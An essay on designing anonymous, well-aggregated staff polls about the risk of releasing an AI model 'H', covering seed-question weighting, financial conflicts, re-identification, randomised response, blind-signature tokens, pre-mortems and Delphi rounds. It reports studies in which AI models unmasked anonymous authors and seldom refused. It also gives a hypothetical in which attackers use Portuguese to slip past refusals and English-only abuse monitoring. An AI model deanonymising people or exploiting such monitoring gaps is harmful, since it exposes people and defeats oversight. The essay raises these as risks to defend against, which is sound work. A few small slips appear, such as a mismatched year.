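The first such tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Robert Clemen found the weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. These tests left out one question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue biased them against the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the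 seed questions and tested them on the rest, the weights performed better in 26 of 33 newer studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later updated the count to 42 of 49.

Cooke invented the weighting method, and the forecast with the higher product of his two scores wins these comparisons. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. The weighted forecasts won because their ranges were narrower. That is a doubtful advantage in a release decision, where a confident wrong answer could do more damage than admitting that nobody knows.

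Cooke and colleagues make a more persuasive case that some experts really are better than others. They randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not produce differences in performance as large as those in the real panels. Cooke said in Resources magazine that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status, which is a good reason not to give a research director's answer extra weight.

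Good forecasters are hard to identify from a short quiz. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions make good forecasters even harder to identify. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In Calleo's simulations, the usual scoring rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. An AI company would soon run into this problem. If H turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, its results on 20 hacking tests would all be higher than expected, and researchers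 who had made sensible forecasts would all look incompetent.

Weights probably help most when the quality of respondents varies a lot. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used AI models as the experts and found that equal weights worked well when all the models were strong, but Cooke's method did better when unreliable ones were added. If the same is true of people, seed questions would be more useful in a poll of all technical staff than in a poll of H's testers.

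The organiser also has to keep the answers to seed questions out of the shared evidence. Asking about tests that will finish a week or two after the poll avoids this problem. Names are unnecessary if the seed questions and the release questions are on the same form. But following one person's record across several releases requires a lasting code, which makes anonymity harder to guarantee. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the experts gave their estimates confidentially to a facilitator, who hid their identities when presenting the answers and weights.

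A company would do better to give everyone's answers equal weight in its first few polls and publish the seed scores alongside the result. Estimating how many attacks will succeed is a different skill from telling a 1-in-2,000 risk from a 1-in-200 one, and nobody knows how well skill at the first predicts skill at the second. Cooke's cut-off could also give zero weight to the one person who ran the most important test.

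### Shares in the company

Even a well-calibrated researcher may have a large financial stake in the launch. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each before they began trading on November 19, 2026. At that price, its employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*). Early hires pull the average up. Cameron relayed an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half the staff, had more than $10 million each.

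Employees can sell their stock only in stages. Fore reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) listed further releases of more than 300 million locked-up shares on each of four dates between December 15 and February 2. A poll this winter could easily fall a few days before some respondents can sell more of their stock.

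Anonymity protects researchers from retaliation by their managers, but it doesn't remove their financial conflict of interest. If a delay would cut the share price by 2%, someone with $10 million in shares would lose $200,000. Few people would lie to avoid that loss, since one answer among 45 barely changes the result. It is more likely that their shares will lead them to sincerely find the reassuring evidence more convincing.

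A catastrophe would also hurt the shares, so employees who can't sell for months have some reason to be careful. But even if a disaster would make the shares worthless, a 1-in-2,000 chance of one lowers their expected value by 0.05%, compared with 2% for a delay. On these figures, someone who cared just about their shares would want the delay only if it removed a risk of more than 1 in 50. This calculation leaves out people killed or harmed outside the company.

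Anthropic could not solve this by polling only staff without shares, because nearly every employee is now a millionaire on paper, according to the estimates Cameron cited.

### People who expect danger

Safety teams may lean the other way. Many people presumably join them because they already think AI is dangerous, so they may give H a high risk before seeing the test results. But they may also do so because they ran the tests and understood them, and no one can tell which from the estimate alone.

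In METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI in the value of their work than any other group it examined, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps. They may have been biased towards scepticism, or they may have been the only group that had learned to correct for that tendency.

Comparing each group's answers with its own earlier ones partly solves the problem. If the safety team put the risk at 3% for each of the last five models and does so again for H, executives learn little about H. If the team goes from 3% to 10%, something about this model has alarmed people who were already worried. A product team's move from 0.1% to 1% is an even stronger signal, although its estimate is still the lowest of any group.

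### Reporting by role and adding outsiders

Executives can make these comparisons only if the company reports results by role. An overall median of 0.5% could mean that almost everyone thinks the risk is about 0.5%, or that the testers say 3% and the product team says 0.1%. But when a group is small, its result can reveal how its members answered. Role labels also make answers easier to dismiss, since an executive who wants to launch can say that the safety team always worries.

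The company could also put the same questions to people who own none of its shares, a condition Anthropic already sets for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. But these outsiders would need the same evidence and as much time with H as the staff. That takes time and means sharing security details the company would rather keep private. Outsiders who hope to be invited to test the next model may also soften their answers.

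Todd's comparison suggests choosing outsiders who know the field. Superforecasters were among the slowest to see how quickly AI would improve, so for H a company would do better with security researchers who have spent years studying real attacks. Five or ten of them would be enough to report their estimates separately. If they put the risk at 3% and the staff at 0.3%, executives could not tell from the numbers whether the staff knew more or had more to lose. The executives could ask the staff which evidence justified the lower figure, then show it to the outsiders.

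## Making the answers anonymous in a small organisation

In a poll of 60 researchers, colleagues can often guess who said what, especially when only a handful of people ran the important tests. Protecting respondents makes the results less precise or less detailed. It also prevents the company from asking individuals what they meant, which Anthropic did after its Opus 4.6 survey. Anonymity is worth these drawbacks only if it makes people more candid.

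### Whether anonymity makes people more candid

In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had separate evidence about whether 79 of them had cheated, so they could check those students' answers. Of the students who had cheated, 25% admitted it when promised confidentiality and 74% when the questionnaire was anonymous. Whether the researchers described a behaviour as common or rare made no difference. A form that nobody can trace may therefore encourage honest answers more than a friendly message from the chief executive saying that everyone has doubts.

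Estimating the chance that model H will contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack takes more thought than reporting whether one has cheated, and anonymity may reduce the effort researchers put in. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (2012), by Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues, reports three experiments with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to admit more unflattering things, but it consistently made their answers less accurate and led them to take more shortcuts, probably because people take less care when nobody can hold them to account.

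AI researchers probably care more about a release than students care about a questionnaire, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller. The company can also keep the anonymous form short and leave long technical arguments to the ordinary round of named comments. Seed questions would expose some careless answers, since anyone who types numbers at random will do badly on them.

The best workplace evidence comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), which tested ways of asking about abuse by supervisors at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two plants and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to have noise added to their answers. For theensuing noisy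 responses, the survey system kept every "yes" but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewer explained this beforehand, so workers knew that anyone who reported abuse would not be the only one recorded as doing so.

Among workers who answered directly, with no other protection, 9.9% reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. After subtracting the false "yes" answers, the researchers found that adding noise raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra worker in 22 for each type. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, a large increase partly because so few workers reported it when they answered directly.

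Confusion about the procedure seems unlikely to explain the extra "yes" answers. About 9% of workers got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but when the researchers counted all their answers as "no", the gains were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The interviewers also asked everyone a sensitive question about leave requests, this time without adding noise. Workers who had just had the noise explained to them were no more likely to complain, which suggests they understood which answers it protected. Boudreau and colleagues concede that general reassurances in the script, such as saying it was safe to report a problem, may still have helped. They also had no independent record of harassment, so they had to assume that the extra reports were true.

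In another part of the experiment, interviewers left out questions about a worker's team and supervisor. This did not significantly increase reporting, although the estimates were imprecise. Omitting details from a form may not make employees feel much safer if they suspect the company could find those details anyway.

A garment worker has much more to fear from a supervisor than most AI researchers do, so anonymity could increase candour much less at an AI laboratory. The experiments suggest that it will help most with opinions that staff think could damage them, such as a belief that executives would ignore a serious test result.

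### How published results identify people

Suppose six people tested H's hacking ability, and the company reports that on average they see a 10% chance of serious harm. One of them answered late, and an earlier draft gave the average of the other five as 2%. Six answers that average 10% add up to 60, and five that average 2% add up to 10, so the sixth person said 50%. Anyone who saw both averages could work this out without seeing the individual forms. The other five could also work it out from the reported average by sharing their answers.

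Reporting the median would have hidden who gave the sixth answer, but it would also have hidden the warning in that answer. If the first five answers were 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and 3%, the median is 2% with or without the sixth.

Employers often withhold results for groups smaller than five or ten. This helps, but readers can still work out a small group's answers by subtracting one large group's results from another's. If 14 of all 60 respondents want to delay H, and 9 of the 55 who aren't managers do, then all five managers want to delay it. Before publishing any two figures, the organiser should check that the group of people counted in one but not the other also meets the minimum size. With a minimum of ten, the company could report 18 testers as one group but could not split them into hacking and biology testers.

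A large group gives no protection when everyone in it agrees. If all 18 testers vote to delay, every executive knows how each of them voted. The company can limit this by deciding beforehand to report any share above 80% as "more than 80%".

Questions about people's experience with H create a similar problem, because only one person may have spent more than 100 hours on hacking tests. The form should offer broad bands, such as "under 10", "10 to 40" and "over 40", and the company should never publish hours and type of work together. The company should also group the probability estimates into ranges, because a colleague who has said "1 in 7,000" in meetings is easy to spot in a list of exact answers.

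### Comments that reveal their author

Written comments are harder to protect than numbers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave AI models 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time without web access, writing samples or a list of suspects. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, a list of 3,672 possible names raised its success to 76%. It could not have scored above 84%, because some reviewers were not on the list.

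A manager trying to find out who wrote a poll comment would have a list of perhaps 60 names and could also supply the model with years of each person's chat messages. But the comment itself would be short, and Fable 5.2 identified the writers of only 14% of stories shorter than 500 words, compared with 43% of those longer than 4,000. Its accuracy also depends heavily on its familiarity with the writer. It named none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but correctly named 76% of those it rated as most familiar. A senior researcher with many publications is therefore easier to identify than a new engineer. These experiments did not cover staff polls, so the success rate for a two-sentence comment from a known group of colleagues is uncertain.

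Asking an AI model to rewrite the comments helps somewhat. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of another set of private reviews, the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon at identifying the writers fell from about 41% to about 15%. The company can't rely on models refusing to identify people, since even the two that refused most often did so for fewer than 2% of the texts.

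Rewriting a comment also leaves in place content that can identify its writer. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of AI-run interviews with 125 scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent with web search on the 33 who had discussed their past research. They judged, but could not fully verify, that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave up on the rest. The agent cost $1 to $4 per person to run. Colleagues may be able to identify a writer without any software. If a comment says that nobody has tested H against attackers who split one job across many accounts, they will suspect the person who has been asking for that test all month.

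The form should warn people that others may recognise their comments. The host should store comments separately from the votes and estimates, so that someone who recognises a comment doesn't also learn how its author voted. This prevents executives from seeing which reason goes with which estimate, but the added privacy justifies that loss. An editor from outside the company can merge similar comments and remove personal details before anyone inside reads them. Because the editor sees the originals, the form should say that comments are confidential at best, not anonymous.

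### Timing and company devices

If the number of answers rises from 44 to 45 just after a colleague mentions filling in the form, an organiser watching the count knows whose answer has arrived. To prevent this, the system should not save submission times, should shuffle the answers and should show no results until the poll closes. Reminders should go to everyone, because reminding only the people who haven't answered requires a record of who has.

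An employer can log the websites that a work laptop visits, and some monitoring software also captures the screen. For its own survey of AI company staff, the whistleblower group AIWI recommends using a personal device on a private network and provides a code to scan with a phone. This is awkward for a release poll because the test results on H have to stay on company systems. Staff could read the questions and the evidence on their work laptops, then answer on their phones using a form that shows only "Question 1", "Question 2" and the answer boxes. The outside host would not see the model's name or its release date.

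### Adding noise to the answers

Even with these precautions, somebody might obtain the individual answers and work out whose they are. Randomised response still protects respondents, because it makes each answer unreliable evidence of what the person thinks. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced the method in 1965. In a common version, respondents privately roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and answer honestly otherwise.

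Many people don't follow the instructions for randomised response, in which a die tells some respondents to say "yes" whatever the truth is. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults that respondents were either unable or unwilling to use the technique properly. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the problem grows when an employer repeats the survey. Worried employees refuse to say "yes" when the die tells them to, which makes every remaining "yes" more suspicious and discourages others from saying it. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had the survey system add the noise to the answers.

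A release poll could do the same with one question: "Should we delay H?" Suppose the software records every "yes" correctly and changes each "no" to "yes" with probability 0.2. If T is the true share of people who want a delay, the share that the company should expect to see, L, is

L = T + 0.2 × (1 − T) = 0.2 + 0.8T

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true share:

T = (L − 0.2) / 0.8

Suppose 12 of 60 respondents, or 20%, want to delay. The software records all 12 as objectors. It also changes, on average, a fifth of the other 48 answers to "yes", which adds 9.6 false objectors. The expected total is 21.6 out of 60, or 36%, from which the formula gives the true share, (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 20%. If someone sees "yes" beside a colleague's name, the chance that the colleague really objected is 12 / 21.6, or 56%.

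Noise also makes the estimate less precise. If we treat the 60 as a random sample from a larger staff, the estimate's standard error (roughly the typical size of a chance error) is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or 5.2 percentage points, without noise. With noise, the recorded share has a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 60), or 6.2 points. The formula for T divides by 0.8, so the estimate's standard error rises to 7.7 points. The 95% range around an estimate of 20% widens from about 10–30% to about 5–35%.

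More noise gives more protection and a worse estimate, as these figures for the same 60 people show:

| Chance that a "no" becomes a "yes" | Expected recorded objectors | Chance that a recorded objector is real | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100% | 5.2 points |
| 0.1 | 16.8 | 71% | 6.4 points |
| 0.2 | 21.6 | 56% | 7.7 points |
| 0.5 | 36 | 33% | 12.6 points |

If the company wanted to ask only these 60 people, an ordinary count has no sampling error, but noise at 0.2 adds an error of about 5.8 points. The company can cut this to about 2.6 points by randomly selecting exactly 12 of the 60 forms in advance and recording those as "yes" whatever the person answers. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this method, but they warn that it protects people less if the data leak. For example, in a team of five with exactly one preselected form, two recorded "yes" answers prove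 that somebody on the team objected.

The method works worst when very few people object. If only two of the 60 want a delay, the company should expect to record 13.6 objectors, only 15% of them real. With independent noise, the typical error is almost four people, so executives could not tell two objectors from none. If chance produces too few recorded objections, the formula can give a negative number. In a poll of this size, the noise would have hidden the objections of the two Thiokol engineers who argued against launching Challenger.

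In a poll of 1,000 technical staff, by contrast, the same level of noise gives a standard error of only 1.9 points for a true share of 20%, a small loss of accuracy for protecting everyone who objects. Noise is therefore better suited to a large poll than to a poll of H's testers. It also suits a yes-or-no vote much better than a probability estimate, since a random change from 1 in 2,000 to 3% could outweigh the real answers.

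The organiser should not give respondents a lasting code if the software adds fresh noise at each release. Someone who never objects has a 1 in 3,125 chance of appearing as an objector five times in a row, so five recorded objections under one code almost certainly include a real one. Since the software never changes a "yes" (an objection), every recorded "no" is genuine. A recorded "no" could embarrass a safety researcher who privately supports a release that the rest of the team opposes.

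### Who should run the poll

The company's own survey tool is the fastest choice and keeps confidential material inside the company. But staff usually log in to it under their own names, so the poll is confidential rather than anonymous. If the company has no time to arrange anything better, it should say who can see individual answers and how long it will keep them.

Having an outside company host the poll makes it harder for managers to see individual answers. The contract can forbid the host to give the employer individual answers or results for small groups. But the employer is still the host's customer, and a court may be able to order the host to hand over whatever it keeps. Many survey services also email each person a unique link, which connects their answers to their email address. A single link for everybody avoids this, but then one person can answer repeatedly or forward the link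 to someone outside the company.

AIWI faces this problem in its 2026 survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The survey, developed with Coventry University, asks what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, which channels they have and how their companies evaluate what they report. Every question is optional, including where the respondent works. Asking for a company email address would break the anonymity AIWI promises, so it looks for indirect signs that respondents are genuine. It recruits through selected channels, includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, checks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, and removes contradictory answers.

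These checks would probably catch a bored stranger, but a former employee could pass the quiz, and a current employee could pass it several times. Checking respondents can also conflict with protecting them. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. This may be harmless, such as recording how long people take, but a nervous employee would want to know. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no findings appear to be public yet. The checks will make it more likely that the answers come from real employees, but they can't establish what share of the six companies' staff holds any given view.

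An employer has an advantage over AIWI because it knows who its employees are. It can use a blind signature, a method the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s, to give each employee one vote without learning how anyone voted. In the RSA version, the company publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N, and the numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original.

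1. The employee's phone picks a random token, m, and a random disguise, r. It sends the company m × rᵉ, which looks like any other random number.
2. The company checks that the employee is on the list and hasn't already had a token. It raises the number to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ × r.
3. The phone divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, the company's signature on a token that it has never seen.
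4. When the poll opens, the phone sends the host m, mᵈ and the answers. The host raises mᵈ to the power e, checks that the result is m, and rejects any token that someone has already used.

The company knows who collected a token, but it can't connect an answer to a person because any number it signed could match any token that comes back. Working systems add a step to prevent forgery. The company can also report answers from H's testers and everyone else separately, without asking people which group they belong to, by using a different secret number for each group.

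Tokens hide only the link between a name and a form. Someone could still be identified by a recognisable comment, by belonging to a group as small as six, or by timing, if they collect a token at 3:00 and an answer arrives at 3:01. To avoid the timing problem, everyone should collect their tokens several days before the poll opens. Staff also have to trust the software on their phones, so someone other than the company should write it or at least inspect it.

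A company with 60 respondents in one building could use paper to get much of the same protection. An outside firm prints 60 random codes and seals them in identical envelopes. Each researcher signs a list, draws an envelope from a box and later types the code into the host's form, which accepts each code only once. Testers and other staff draw from separate boxes. Before the poll opens, two people who don't work for the launch team shred the envelopes that nobody took, so that no one can use the spare codes to vote in place of absent colleagues.

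## Running the exercise with pre-mortems, private estimates and a second round

The company could email 60 researchers the four questions about model H and close the poll the next day. In a fuller exercise, respondents read the evidence, imagine that the release went badly and write down why, and then estimate the risk privately. They then see everyone's estimates and reasons without names, discuss them, and make a second private estimate.

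The obvious objection is that this takes too long. Anthropic released major Claude models in July, September and November 2026, so a month-long poll would take up half the time between releases.

### A timetable for model H

H is due for release on Monday, March 1, and the version in the poll is ready on February 15. The exercise could take five working days:

| Day | What respondents do | Time per person |
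|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 16 | Read the test results, the safeguards and the list of what nobody tested | 2 hours |
| Wednesday, February 17 | Write a pre-mortem alone | 30 minutes |
| Thursday, February 18 | Read the combined list of imagined failures, then give private estimates | 45 minutes |
| Friday, February 19 | See the anonymous spread of estimates and the reasons, then discuss them | 90 minutes |
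| Monday, February 22 | Give private estimates again | 20 minutes |

Each person spends about five hours on the exercise, so 60 people spend about 300 hours, or about two months of full-time work for one person. Executives then have a week to run a short test or postpone the launch. The schedule works only if the company has written the questions, handed out the voting tokens and booked the outside editor before February 15. The editor has to merge comments on Wednesday and Thursday evenings.

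### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein set out the usual procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A leader briefs the team on a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite or to avoid office politics. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan.

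In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, someone who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and using it helped the project succeed.

Participants in a pre-mortem are expected to find faults, even though doing so in an ordinary meeting may look disloyal. McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein's company, remembered feeling pressure as a new graduate to earn a place in the room by saying something insightful. That pressure usually encourages people to agree with their seniors, but in a pre-mortem it encouraged them to think of problems.

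A release poll should adapt Klein's version by keeping everything in writing, so that no manager speaks first. For H, the form could include this prompt: "It is March 1, 2028. Attackers used H in a cyberattack that caused more than $1 billion in damage. What happened, and what should we have tested or done differently in February 2027?"

### The claim of a 30% gain

Articles recommending pre-mortems often repeat the claim that the exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of failure. The figure comes from Klein, who wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein's source was a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

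Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found people listed about 30% more reasons when they treated an event as certain to have happened. The study did not assess how good the reasons were, so it doesn't support the word "correctly". Someone who lists 13 causes instead of 10 may have added three important ones or three silly ones.

The experiments are still useful for writing the form. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington separately varied whether an event was past or future and whether it was certain. Certainty made the difference, and people explaining an event presented as certain also described more specific incidents. The form should therefore state that the attack happened rather than ask what might go wrong.

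### Whether pre-mortems lead to better decisions

Most later trials measured how confident people felt about a plan. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five ways of evaluating it. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. After the students proposed fixes, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

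*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's plan for handling a security breach. Their confidence fell more after a pre-mortem than after an unrelated task or imagining that the plan had succeeded. In a companion experiment with 43 students, pre-mortems done alone and in groups reduced confidence by similar amounts. This suggests that staff lose little by writing alone, but 43 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

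Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the students' initial confidence in it may have been justified.

A better test is whether people find real dangers. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared pre-mortems with ordinary brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored their lists without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at naming the serious problems that the project's own planners had missed. But the study had only about 20 teams, and a torpedo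 fuse is much better understood than a new AI model.

Better lists may not change what people do, but one field study is encouraging. Fifty-two Army cadets did six timed field exercises in teams, half of them after a short pre-mortem and half after the standard military check of a plan. After a pre-mortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate, and took no longer. However, the cadets saw the results of their mistakes within minutes. In an engineering task, 72 people found about as many problems and solutions by describing the worst case as by doing a pre-mortem, but a later comparison with 82 people found that the pre-mortem produced more reasons.

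*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of studies on pre-mortems, comprising three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. However, people blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results.

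AI researchers could easily do the same by writing that H failed because the attackers were unusually clever, so the form for H includes a question about what the company should have tested or done differently.

Imagining a disaster can also make it seem more likely without any new evidence. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Both groups then gave their imagined winner a better chance. Half an hour of imagining a billion-dollar attack could similarly raise someone's estimate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200.

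The company can reduce this effect by also asking why the year might have passed without an attack. It can also change the order, as in a version described in *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022), where experts make a judgement first, then imagine that it was wrong and, working alone, list reasons why. For H, the software could ask a random half of respondents for a quick estimate before Wednesday's pre-mortem and the other half just after it. A large gap would show that the pre-mortem had changed people's estimates, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

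The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked pre-mortems because they took little effort. In a remark reprinted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017), he guessed that people would generally adjust a plan after one rather than abandon it. It is reasonable to expect the same for H. The list of imagined failures is more likely to lead to an extra test or a stricter limit on accounts than to a cancelled launch.

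Asking an AI model to write the pre-mortem would save time but would not necessarily improve the estimates. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that combined scenario analysis with a pre-mortem and found that it did not significantly improve the models' forecasts. Those models are now old, and a current one could still add useful entries to the list of possible failures after staff have finished their own.

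### Why the first estimates are private

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student said which of three lines matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Students who answered after the actors were wrong about 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students who judged alone. Conformity fell sharply when students could write their answers privately.

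Estimating the risk from H is much harder than comparing lines, so researchers have better reasons to follow their colleagues. A junior engineer who hears the head of security say "1 in 5,000" may sincerely conclude that their own estimate of 1 in 50 is a mistake. Anonymity alone doesn't prevent this, because the engineer could hear the number at lunch and type something close to it later. The company therefore has to collect estimates before the discussion starts.

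Some arithmetic shows how much information the company could lose. Suppose each person's estimate is typically wrong by an amount s. If the errors of n people are independent, the typical error of their average is s / √n. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, it is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If each person's error has a standard deviation of s, the average of 60 estimates has a standard error of 0.13s when the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between people's errors, it rises to 0.56s, about the same as for three independent people. H's testers already share tools and test results, so some correlation is unavoidable, but a discussion before the first estimates would increase it.

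### How US drug panels changed their voting

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried something similar with its advisory committees, whose outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to approve. Members often used to vote aloud, one after another, which raised the worry that later voters would follow earlier ones. The FDA (2008) issued new guidance that August, and the committees moved to voting all at once.

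When FDA advisory committee members voted aloud in turn, about 45% of questions ended in unanimity, compared with 26% after the FDA abolished oral voting. Urfalino and Costa (2015) argued in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* that people had underestimated the effect of this change. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules at about that time, so the voting method may not explain the whole fall.

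*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) uses the change to estimate how often members had followed earlier votes. Its statistical model assumes that some members vote only on their own assessment, while others also take account of earlier votes. The paper estimates that around half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but that only 9% of votes cast in turn went against the member's own assessment for this reason. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often agree with what a member already thinks. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right, since nobody can observe what a member privately believed.

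Voting simultaneously doesn't undo the influence of the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member disagreed with the majority. It found that members whose seats meant they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once, probably because early speakers shaped the majority's opinion. The result for simultaneous votes was only just statistically significant, but it supports taking H's first estimates on Thursday and holding the discussion on Friday.

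None of this research shows that the panels gave better advice after the change. In theory, voting in turn can even help, if members who know little follow members who know a lot. A release poll can keep that advantage by letting people revise their estimates after reading the testers' unsigned reasons.

The FDA rejected secret ballots for its committees as generally inappropriate because the public should be able to see what each expert thinks. That argument is weaker for a company's own staff, whose employer could punish them for their answers.

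### Knowledge that only one person has

Private estimates can all be wrong if each person has only some of the relevant information. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student received all the information, 83% of the groups chose the strongest candidate. In other groups, each student received all the reasons to prefer a weaker candidate but only some of the strongest candidate's good points. The members of these groups had all the information between them, but they spent their time discussing what they all already knew, and fewer than a quarter of the groups chose the strongest candidate.

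Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies that groups whose information was divided this way were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

The same could happen with H. Suppose every tester has read that H refuses 98% of requests for attack software. One tester has noticed that it refuses far fewer requests in Portuguese. An engineer elsewhere knows that the system for catching abusive customers works only in English. Neither fact seems alarming alone, so everyone gives a low estimate. The average would be reassuring, even though the two facts together show that attackers could work in Portuguese without being caught.

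The written pre-mortem should bring out both facts before anyone gives an estimate. If the tester writes that attackers used Portuguese and the engineer writes that the monitoring missed them, all 60 people can connect the two on Thursday morning. The editor therefore has to merge comments carefully, because a summary that said "weaknesses in other languages" would lose the connection.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

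In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for exchanging private estimates in rounds. Participants answer a questionnaire alone, receive a summary of the group's answers and reasons without names, and answer again. They may repeat this several times and don't have to meet.

In an early application, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

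Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which adds a conversation. Experts study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see the anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who makes sure they consider evidence on both sides but does not ask them to agree. Finally, they answer again in private, and the organiser combines the second answers. The plan for H is essentially this protocol with a pre-mortem added.

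### Whether second estimates are more accurate

Delphi groups are generally more accurate than a simple average of individual answers, at least when the answers can be checked. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. The count doesn't show how large the improvements were, and many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions.

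Victoria Hemming and colleagues published a more realistic test of the IDEA protocol in 2018. Seventy-six people in eight groups predicted 14 measurements of the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the discussion and second estimates improved both. One reason for the improvement was that participants discovered they had read some questions differently, as happened in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey. A second round gives everyone the same chance to correct a misreading.

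Seeing other people's numbers can also make a group worse. In a study published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times in a row. When students saw the others' answers, their own answers grew more alike and they became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. An executive who saw H's estimates converge over the weekend could likewise mistake agreement for evidence.

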